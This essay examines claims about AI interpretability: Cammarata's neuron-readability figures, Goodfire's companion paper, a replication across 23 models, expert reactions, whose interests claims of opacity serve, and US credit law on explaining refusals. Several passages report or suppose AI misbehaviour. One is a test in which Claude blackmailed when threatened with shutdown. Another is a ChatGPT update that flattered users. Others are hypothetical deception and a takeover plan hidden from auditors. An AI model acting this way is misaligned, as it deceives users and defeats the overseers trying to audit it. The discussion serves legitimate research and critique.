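| about 70% | a random sample of 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | the neuron has one main meaning |
| 99–100% | the neurons in the last layer of a modified InceptionV1 | the neuron is easy to interpret |
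| about 90% | neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, in a preliminary audit | the pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a neuron's output can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and each end may respond to different text. Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If 180 of the 200 poles on 100 neurons have one main job, then only 80 to 90 of the neurons have one main job at each end, and even those may have a different job at each end. Cammarata says that about another 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs and that 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

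The 90 per cent figure also depends on how much weak activity is included. A neuron that fires strongly for Donald Trump fires weakly for MAGA hats and people around him, and whether that counts as one thing or several is a judgement. Cammarata says in a footnote that he first removed the overall score, then restored it because early reviewers "felt unanchored" without one. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activity, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, which is a weaker condition than responding to only one thing.

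The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures therefore differ in model, unit, tools and definition of success. The 70 per cent figure removes the first difference, because it is for GPT-2 XL, the network studied in 2023. The increase to 70 per cent must come entirely from better tools and an easier question, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed. A neuron may have one main meaning even if a short description of it predicts its activity poorly, and the 2023 project would have counted that neuron as a failure. Sampling error is a minor problem, since with 500 neurons it would move the result by about four points either way. A like-for-like comparison would apply the 2023 scoring to the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons. The blogger thezvi, in a long and mostly favourable assessment, also wrote that there had been no "apples-to-apples jump from 1.7% to 90%".

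The highest figure comes from the best-controlled comparison. Cammarata kept InceptionV1's size and training data and changed only its architecture, using improvements that engineers had since adopted to help deep networks learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to nearly all. He repeated this with versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found them broadly readable throughout. Anyone can browse the network's neurons online and judge for themselves. The network is an image classifier, though, and much simpler than a language model.

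### How 99 per cent became a fact about AI

The headline on 高's article, published the day after the essay, translates roughly as "Overturning everything! Nick Cammarata's long essay declares that AI is not a black box, 99% of neurons clearly visible". 高 says in the article that the figure comes from the last layer of modern vision models, but the headline omits both the layer and the type of model. A reader in October 2026 would naturally take "AI" to mean chatbots. Another page on the Chinese portal Sina reposted the article under the same headline the next morning.

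新浪科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* ("Is AI about to crack its own black box?", 2026), published on the morning of 16 October, a few hours before 高's article, put the share of neurons whose function people can explain at 90 per cent. Chinese readers could thus find two figures for what looked like the same quantity.

European outlets made larger and vaguer claims. In Spain, Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* said in its headline that a scientist believes he is about to solve the problem of not understanding AI, though the article says Cammarata offers a hypothesis and no definitive proof. In Romania, Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile* linked the essay to fears that AI could destroy humanity.

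The numbers in these articles came from Cammarata's 26,000-word essay, which included several percentages. He also gave a caveat that is hard to fit in a headline, writing that one should not hold any single score too tightly.

### The companion paper

On 10 November Goodfire published the technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). Cammarata is the last of its five authors. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, while the rest stay idle. It describes three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be useless for study and tests each.

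**Sparsity.** A neuron can have a short description only if it matters just some of the time. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the others to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

A small rise in loss, such as this one of 2.9 per cent, can equal a large step backwards in training, because each further reduction takes much more computing power than the one before. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, criticised studies of sparse autoencoders on these grounds. Leo Gao of OpenAI basically agreed and supported converting such losses into computing power. If, for illustration, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by a tenth, the pruned model would be level with one trained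 on a little over half the computing power. That is still a good result for a model that has lost 92 per cent of its expert neurons' activity on every token, and the researchers describe the effect on its abilities as modest.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped the cases that work in the same way into "modes", rather than sorting them by the topic of the text that activates the neuron. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that mattered far more than the others. The method partly answers the complaint that "one job" is a matter of taste, since two topics count as one job only if the network handles them in the same way. The researchers also concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", which Cammarata's title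 barely allows for.

**Prediction.** AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A second model then received the description and had to pass three tests:

- It judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, with 95 per cent accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted the neuron's activity token by token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and put the predictions in its place, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could undo.
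- It wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The third test is the most impressive, because it is hard to write such text from a vague description. The first is the easiest, because even a description as loose as "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from nearly any random passage. The 95 per cent therefore does not show that the descriptions are precise. The 73 per cent is a share of what could be restored for a single neuron, in the range where that neuron fires strongly. Replacing many neurons at once is harder, as Bushnaq pointed out for autoencoders, because the errors in one layer may add to those in the next.

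Labels for parts of a network have proved unreliable before. *The Story So Far*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes how a sparse autoencoder feature that researchers thought meant "God" might turn out to activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Tigges's team has at least tested its labels in both directions, from text to neuron and from neuron to text.

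The paper also includes random-direction baselines. A direction here is a weighted mixture of many neurons, and there is no reason to expect a random one to be a natural unit of the network. The baselines matter because a capable AI agent can probably find something to write about any pattern of activity. If it described random mixtures as well as it described neurons, its success would reflect its own ability and not a property of the network. The abstract gives the 95 and 73 per cent figures without the corresponding figures for random directions, which anyone quoting the abstract should also look for.

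Goodfire published the paper on its own website, and the experiments cover one model. But there is other evidence that neurons are usable. Nearly a year earlier, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits through neurons directly and found them as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features on the same tasks. They were a different group, which included Transluce, and the ICML conference accepted their paper in 2026. Their work supports Cammarata's advice to study neurons, but not his claim that nearly all of them have a single function.

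### Twenty-three other models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 November, checks the sparsity result. The post is unreviewed and the group's first on the site, so its figures need confirming. The group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss as in Goodfire's paper.

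In all four families of ordinary models, those without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, which supports Goodfire's claim. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That number rose about sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in Granite, whose models span a much narrower range of sizes.

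A researcher who spent five seconds reading a one-line description of each of those 286,000 neurons would need about fifty working days to cover a single token. Cammarata wants AI agents to do the work because they can read faster, though someone would then have to check the agents.

The group also questioned the figure of 320 out of 4,096. Goodfire's model has a shared expert that works on every token, and Tigges's team had left it untouched. When the group included the shared expert, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8 per cent. When they ranked all the neurons together, it needed 12 per cent to stay within the same loss. That is still sparse, but the share is about half as large again as Goodfire's.

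Part of the apparent tidiness may come from the router. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens the router sends there, so it can look selective without being so. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group had not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result may not hold there.

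The post's title claims more than the experiment shows. A model can need many neurons per token even if each neuron has one clear function, and the group measured only how many neurons each token needs. It has announced a second study, in which it will label neurons to test the 90 per cent figure directly.

### Who was impressed

The strongest praise came from people at OpenAI. Ball, who now works there, wrote on the day the essay came out that it "may be one of the most important single days in deep learning history". An employee who posts as roon expected that people might remember it as "a major moment in scientific history", and thought even Eliezer Yudkowsky would have to lower his p(doom), the estimated chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Neither is an interpretability researcher. In a post quoted by thezvi, Evžen Wybitul complained that half of his feed was OpenAI people from outside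 the field greeting the essay as the second coming of Christ, while the other half was interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who thought it was "fine".

Ball was more careful in a longer piece in Hyperdimensional, where he warned that Cammarata may well be wrong, or may be right about his finding but wrong about what it means. He particularly liked the idea that a neuron works less like a noun than like a gate that controls what passes through a region of the network.

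Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. This is partly a dispute about words. Whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are one meaning or two depends on what the count is for. The same neuron responds to both, so an auditor who finds it active still has to read the context to know which one activated it.

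*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, which is about whether single neurons have a main function, not about a model's workings as a whole. There is no agreed unit for measuring "inner workings", so Hilton's figure is best read as an emphatic "almost nothing".

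Yudkowsky answered with a parable and did not accept the conclusions, though thezvi thinks Yudkowsky lowered his p(doom) slightly. thezvi himself considers the work solid and meaningful but overstated in some ways. He thinks it makes some useful tasks look easier, but he doesn't think it shows that interpretability is close to being solved, let alone alignment.

### Describing neurons and guaranteeing behaviour

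Cammarata argues for a larger payoff in four steps. First, networks group related things and pack unrelated ones together too rarely to matter, if at all, so ordinary science on neurons can begin. Second, that science goes better than people expect with modern models and tools. Third, it gets easier as it proceeds, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. The fourth step, which he labels "highly speculative", is that this science might provide most of what interpretability needs, possibly soon.

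He concludes from the crossword argument that, for safety work, mapping a whole network may be easier than finding one part of it. An auditor who searches unexplained neurons for "deception" is relying on a human word, and the network may produce deceptive behaviour from many smaller parts that don't match that word. Advocates of probes would reply that a rough lie detector is useful now, while the complete map doesn't exist.

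Nanda objects that a map of single neurons would leave things out. People may understand some of what a neuron does, but they will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. He imagines the neuron for pointed objects firing together with one for socks as part of a plan to take over the world. Both labels would be correct, but neither would reveal the plan. HeadTopics reports him making the same point, that researchers have to explain how neurons connect. Tigges and colleagues do trace connections for individual neurons, which is a start on the fourth of the five questions, about the steps that led to an output. But predicting one neuron's activity from its description is a much smaller task than predicting what a model will do when hundreds of thousands of neurons act together on an untested prompt.

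The last of the five questions, whether anyone can rule a behaviour out, depends on the unexplained neurons. The LessWrong figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles. If 2 to 4 per cent of those poles were unexplained, as in Qwen3-32B, there would be between 50,000 and 110,000 unexplained poles. They may be harmless, but an auditor could not tell from the number that have been explained.

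Average loss is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose a model writes a blackmail threat in one conversation in 10,000. Deleting whatever produces the threat would hardly change the loss on ordinary text. A researcher could set 92 per cent of the activity to zero, find that the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, and still not know whether she had removed the source of the threat.

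## Whom each claim serves

Goodfire sells interpretability, so it gains if people believe a network's neurons are readable. Andreessen Horowitz stood to gain in 2023 if legislators believed the black-box problem had been solved. Google and Anthropic, by contrast, have admitted that they do not fully understand their own models, and some critics think this serves them too.

The table compares the seven cases. Its last column lists what each speaker might gain, inferred from the speaker's position, but a possible gain does not prove a motive.

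| Case | Speaker | Audience | Claim | Request | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, academics | Researchers, then science readers | A theory opens the black box | None | Scientific credit |
| 2023 | Sundar Pichai, Google | Television viewers | Nobody can quite tell why a model gave an answer | Regulation and treaties | Acceptance of Bard's release |
| 2023–24 | Andreessen Horowitz, investors | President Biden, the Senate, the House of Lords | The industry has solved the problem | No strict rules for open models | Freedom for the start-ups it funds |
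| April 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Rivals, researchers, governments | We do not understand our models, but soon may | More research, disclosure rules, export controls | Recruits and a product advantage |
| June 2025 | Axios columnists | Political readers | The companies do not know why their models work | More oversight, by implication | Readers |
| July–September 2026 | Anthropic researchers | Researchers and the press | A tool shows what Claude is "thinking but not saying", yet audits are getting harder | New auditing techniques | A reputation for safety |
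| October 2026 | Nick Cammarata, Goodfire | Researchers, then the press | Most neurons are understandable | Study neurons directly | Investors and customers |

Google and Anthropic, which build large models, both said they did not understand how the models work, though Anthropic also reported progress. The boldest claims of understanding came from two academics, an investment firm and an interpretability start-up, none of which sells a large language model. Companies that build the models may find it useful to say this, or the people who train them may have tried to explain them and know how hard it is. Seven cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

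### What each audience hears

Casado and Amodei gave legislators contradictory accounts of AI, and each made a request that suited him. But neither wanted a law requiring companies to explain their models' outputs. Casado thought public scrutiny of open models made strict rules unnecessary, and Amodei thought the tools for explaining outputs were not ready.

Investors and customers need to know whether a product works. Altman admitted in Geneva that OpenAI had not solved interpretability, but said its systems behaved in well-understood ways, which is what matters to a buyer. Other firms sell explanations. Mike Capps told senators that mainstream AI was a black box and presented his own company's method as the alternative, and Amodei expects lenders to pay for models whose decisions they can explain.

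Researchers choosing a field and funders choosing a cause want a problem that is unsolved but solvable. Amodei described interpretability as both when he invited people to apply to Anthropic's interpretability team. Goodfire did the same in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, where it guessed that there are fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in the world and asked for "radically more investment, energy, and talent".

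Speakers seldom ask the general public for anything so specific. Pichai wanted patience with an experimental chatbot, and newspapers want attention, which they get by printing the strongest version of either claim. Axios called the companies' ignorance "indisputable", and a Chinese headline presented a result about one layer of an image classifier as a fact about AI. Viewers and readers also have few ways to check these claims, whereas a bank that buys a model soon finds out whether it can produce reasons for a decision.

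### The theory that mystery protects companies

*Enchanted Determinism*, a 2020 academic article by Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford, gives the fullest statement of the idea that professed ignorance is useful to companies. Campolo was at the University of Chicago, and Crawford was at New York University and Microsoft Research. The article starts from the sociologist Max Weber, who described the modern world as disenchanted because its people believe that calculation can in principle master everything and that no mysterious forces are at work. Deep learning is entirely calculation, yet its own experts describe it as magic. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an interviewer that to a large extent it was "still a kind of magic".

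Campolo and Crawford call this combination of mystery and predictive power enchanted determinism. Their argument has five steps:

1. Deep learning often predicts well, but no theory fully explains why.
2. Researchers, companies and journalists describe the gap in the language of magic, genius or alien minds.
3. This language draws attention away from the people who chose the training data, the categories and the purpose.
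4. Institutions use the systems to judge people, for example in lending or bail, because of their reported accuracy.
5. When the systems do harm, their makers can ask, "how could we have known?", and the people harmed don't know what to dispute or whom to blame.

One of their examples is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. They took photographs from a dating website, used a neural network to turn each face into 4,096 scores, and trained a simple statistical model to guess from those scores whether the person was gay or straight. The model was right 81 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges hired online. Wang and Kosinski suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive.

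Campolo and Crawford reply that beating one group of hired judges shows very little about human abilities. They also point out that the study included only white faces and two orientations, and relied on what people had written on a dating site to determine who was gay. A dating photograph also reflects how people choose to present themselves, which may be what the model picked up. As with PaLM's Bengali, a claim about a machine's uncanny powers distracted from ordinary questions about its data.

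Campolo and Crawford write that the language of magic is more than marketing, since critics and the public use it too, and that it matters most when the systems succeed. Some later writers put more weight on the speakers' intentions. The legal scholars Thomasen and Kellen, in *Smoke & Mirrors* (2025), summarise the theory as showing that people use claims of magic strategically to avoid legal or moral responsibility. Damien Williams argues in *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) that hype lets developers claim to have built something very powerful that they neither control nor are responsible for.

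Emily Bender, who criticised Pichai in 2023, doubts that there is much mystery. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) recalls the field's old hope that people would understand the mind if they could build one. Given that hope, she finds it "quite suspect" when promoters of language models call the source of their systems' capabilities mysterious. She writes that these capabilities are extrapolated from scores on particular tests. A model that only repeats likely sequences of words may seem to reason because its testers interpret its output as reasoning.

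Bender's suspicion fits the Bengali story well, because Margaret Mitchell cleared up most of the mystery by looking up the training data. It fits the Dallas experiment less well, because swapping the state features changed the model's answer, whether or not people agree to call the process reasoning.

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, is similarly suspicious of the critics. In 2021 he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's account of a technology's power but turns the promise into a warning. In Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which features Vinsel, the hosts admit that their own newsroom is often fond of such criticism. On this view, the Axios column about a machine that "went rogue" advertised the machine for free. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start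 Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that critical researchers study hyped inventions that few people use yet and neglect technologies that do harm now.

### Evidence for and against the theory

The mild version of the theory is that talk of mystery distracts people from questions they could answer. The Bengali episode and the face study both support it. The strong version, that companies use ignorance to escape responsibility, needs more evidence. It would have to show that companies plead ignorance when someone tries to hold them to account, and that courts, regulators or the public accept the plea. Researchers could help test this by telling one group that a company does not know why its chatbot gave dangerous advice, telling another that it does, and asking both how much the company is to blame. Campolo and Crawford offer quotations and case studies, which show how people talk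 but not what effect the talk has.

Among the seven cases, Pichai's appeal to the human mind comes closest to the strong version. But Bender publicly attacked that answer, and Pichai called for regulation in the same programme. The Andreessen Horowitz letter counts against the theory. The firm wanted to avoid regulation more openly than any other speaker, and it tried to do so by claiming that the industry had solved the problem. Anthropic's blackmail test does not fit either. A team member said it was meant to give policymakers something vivid, and a company seeking to escape attention would not have designed such a test.

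Companies also avoided blame for their software long before anyone found it mysterious. Bender cites four obstacles to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed in 1996: many people contribute to any system, licences disclaim liability, users accept bugs as normal, and people blame the computer. All four apply even to an ordinary payroll program that any competent engineer can read, though opacity may add a fifth.

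The ignorance is real, since people with nothing to sell also report it. John Hopfield, who does not sell a chatbot, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Delgado (2026), writing for the Spanish site Computer Hoy, quotes him as saying that he is very nervous about a very powerful phenomenon whose workings "we" do not understand. Ali Rahimi of Google, another of Campolo and Crawford's examples, called the field alchemy to criticize his colleagues' methods.

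Campolo and Crawford could reply that they expected remarks like Hopfield's, since they say the language of mystery spreads well beyond companies. They also accept that theory is lacking. So his remark refutes only the cruder suspicion that the companies made up their ignorance. Open models are better evidence against that suspicion than any remark. University researchers can download every weight of Gemma or Llama, and the first to explain one completely would become famous, but nobody has done it. This doesn't show that companies disclose everything they know, and they often withhold information about their training data.

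Admitting ignorance can also lose a company money, since a hospital or bank that needs reasons for its decisions has reason to buy something else. The admission may make the company look more responsible for any harm its product does, because it released the product knowing that it could not predict the product's behavior. For comparison, in much of the common-law world, a person who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls someone, however careful the keeper was, because nobody can tell what a tiger will do.

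A motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. If a company would claim ignorance whether or not it was ignorant, its claim is not evidence either way. Casado had a motive for saying that the industry had solved the problem, but the evidence that he was wrong came from published research. The critics' accounts need checking too. Campolo and Crawford write that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, analysed "every possible move", but no computer could do that for a whole game of Go, which has far too many possible positions. AlphaGo used neural networks to choose promising moves and searched ahead from those.

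### The business of explaining models

Companies that announce insight into AI models also have interests. Goodfire, reportedly valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, needs its investors and customers to believe that models are dangerously hard to understand and that its methods can change this. In its essay, the company calls AI the most inscrutable technology of our time but rejects the idea that AI "needs to be a black box".

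To show the danger, the essay describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that something felt off. Goodfire argues that better tools might have let OpenAI trace this impression to a cause, which is plausible, but nobody has tried it on that model. The essay also states that Claude "has learned to scheme and blackmail when threatened with shutdown", and does not mention that the company, the emails and the threat in that test were fictional. Goodfire had real problems to cite, but no commercial reason to describe the conditions of the test.

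The case for optimism is better. Goodfire makes the familiar point that a network is easier to experiment on than living tissue, but it also offers a result from Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Goodfire found that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's internal activity. Biologists have worked out that tree independently, so they can check the method's answer. Interpretability research on language models usually lacks such a check. As with a linear probe, though, the result does not show that the model uses the information.

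The essay's optimism also rested partly on sparse autoencoders, which it presents as proof that methods can grow with the models. By October 2026 Cammarata, writing for the same company, Goodfire, had turned against the autoencoders. The company stayed confident while its evidence changed. This might reflect commercial interest, or it might be ordinary science, in which people replace a disappointing method with a better one.

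Investors can also describe the problem accurately. In June 2026 the venture capital firm SignalFire published *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?*, an answer to the "we don't understand AI" story. The essay separates knowing how a model is built from knowing what it has learned, and compares this to physics, where knowing the laws that govern particles does not enable anyone to deduce a living organism. It describes Anthropic's natural language autoencoders as better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. It also notes the oddity that some of the loudest sceptics of language models, such as Yann LeCun, who signed the 2023 letter, think people do understand them.

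SignalFire still overstates a little how well AI is understood. It writes that "we understand" the training data, but outsiders mostly cannot see that data, and Google's chief executive misdescribed PaLM's. The firm also cites a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, but the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. These are small faults compared with the false claim that Andreessen Horowitz sent to two governments. Both firms invest in AI, so that interest alone cannot explain the false claim. Andreessen Horowitz was trying to prevent regulation, whereas SignalFire was writing for founders and developers, who would soon notice if it falsely told them that models were easy to debug.

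### "We cannot explain it" as an excuse for refusing a loan

If claiming not to understand their AI protects companies, it should help them most when someone has a right to an explanation. American credit law is a good test because it gives that right to people whom a lender turns down.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant a statement of specific reasons, or explain how to get one. The same applies if it closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let the lender merely say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons it gives must be the factors it used. If its system lowered someone's score because of the age of their car, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

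In 1976 Congress added a duty for lenders to explain their decisions, partly to leave them less room to discriminate and partly so that people could correct mistakes or improve their credit. The first purpose is close to Campolo and Crawford's concern that decisions nobody can explain are hard to dispute.

A lender that uses a simple scorecard can easily fulfil its duty to give reasons for a refusal. Suppose that it requires 70 points, and that an applicant gets 10 out of 40 for length of employment and 55 out of 60 for payment history, for a total of 65. The main reason for the refusal is length of employment, where the applicant lost 30 points, compared with 5 for payment history. A neural network might refuse people only when they have both a short time in a job and a recent change of address. The lender could still name both factors, but with hundreds of factors that affect one another,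 it may not be able to tell which ones mattered.

In a May 2022 circular to the authorities that enforce the law, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees lenders, said that lenders must comply with their duty to give reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons (Federal Register, 2022). The bureau wrote that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is "not a cognizable defense", meaning that the law does not recognise it as an excuse. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving accurate reasons.

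Some lenders run a second program that estimates, after the fact, the reasons for the first one's decisions. The bureau warned that lenders must be able to check whether these estimates are accurate, which may be impossible for the more opaque models. Lindsey and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their replacement model and dealt with it by intervening in the original model. A lender can run a simpler test by changing one entry on the application, such as the length of employment, and seeing whether the decision changes.

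The law requires less explanation than interpretability researchers seek. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give a reason such as "Your time in your job was too short" without explaining the steps inside the network. Even so, a large language model that reads a whole application as free text would be hard to use, because no list of factors exists in advance and small changes in wording may alter the result. Amodei was therefore right that lenders cannot use such models for mortgages for now, at least to make the decision.

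The CFPB (2023) issued a second circular, on whether lenders that use AI may rely on a standard checklist of reasons when the items on it do not fit. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, under the Trump administration, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. Mondaq's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push* reports that the agency withdrew nearly 70 documents that day. The agency's stated reasons were to reduce the burden on businesses, avoid overlap with other regulators and remove guidance that went beyond the law.

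The withdrawal does not make ignorance a defence. According to its own text, the 2022 circular only interpreted the Act and Regulation B and imposed no legal requirements of its own, so withdrawing it does not repeal the rules. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, titled its paper on the subject "Continued Vitality of 67 Withdrawn CFPB Guidance Documents". *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), from Venable, an American law firm that advises businesses, warns that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue, and suggests that companies document how their policies match the law itself. The CFPB has nonetheless withdrawn the plainest official statement that the excuse fails, and it may now be less eager to bring cases.

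The duty also falls on the lender, not on the company that built the model. A bank that cannot give reasons breaks the law, while the developer loses at most a customer. Pichai could tell a national television audience that "you can't quite tell why it said this" without breaking the Act, but a bank that wrote the same sentence in a refusal letter would break it. The Act covers only credit, so it doesn't help someone a chatbot has misled about a medicine.
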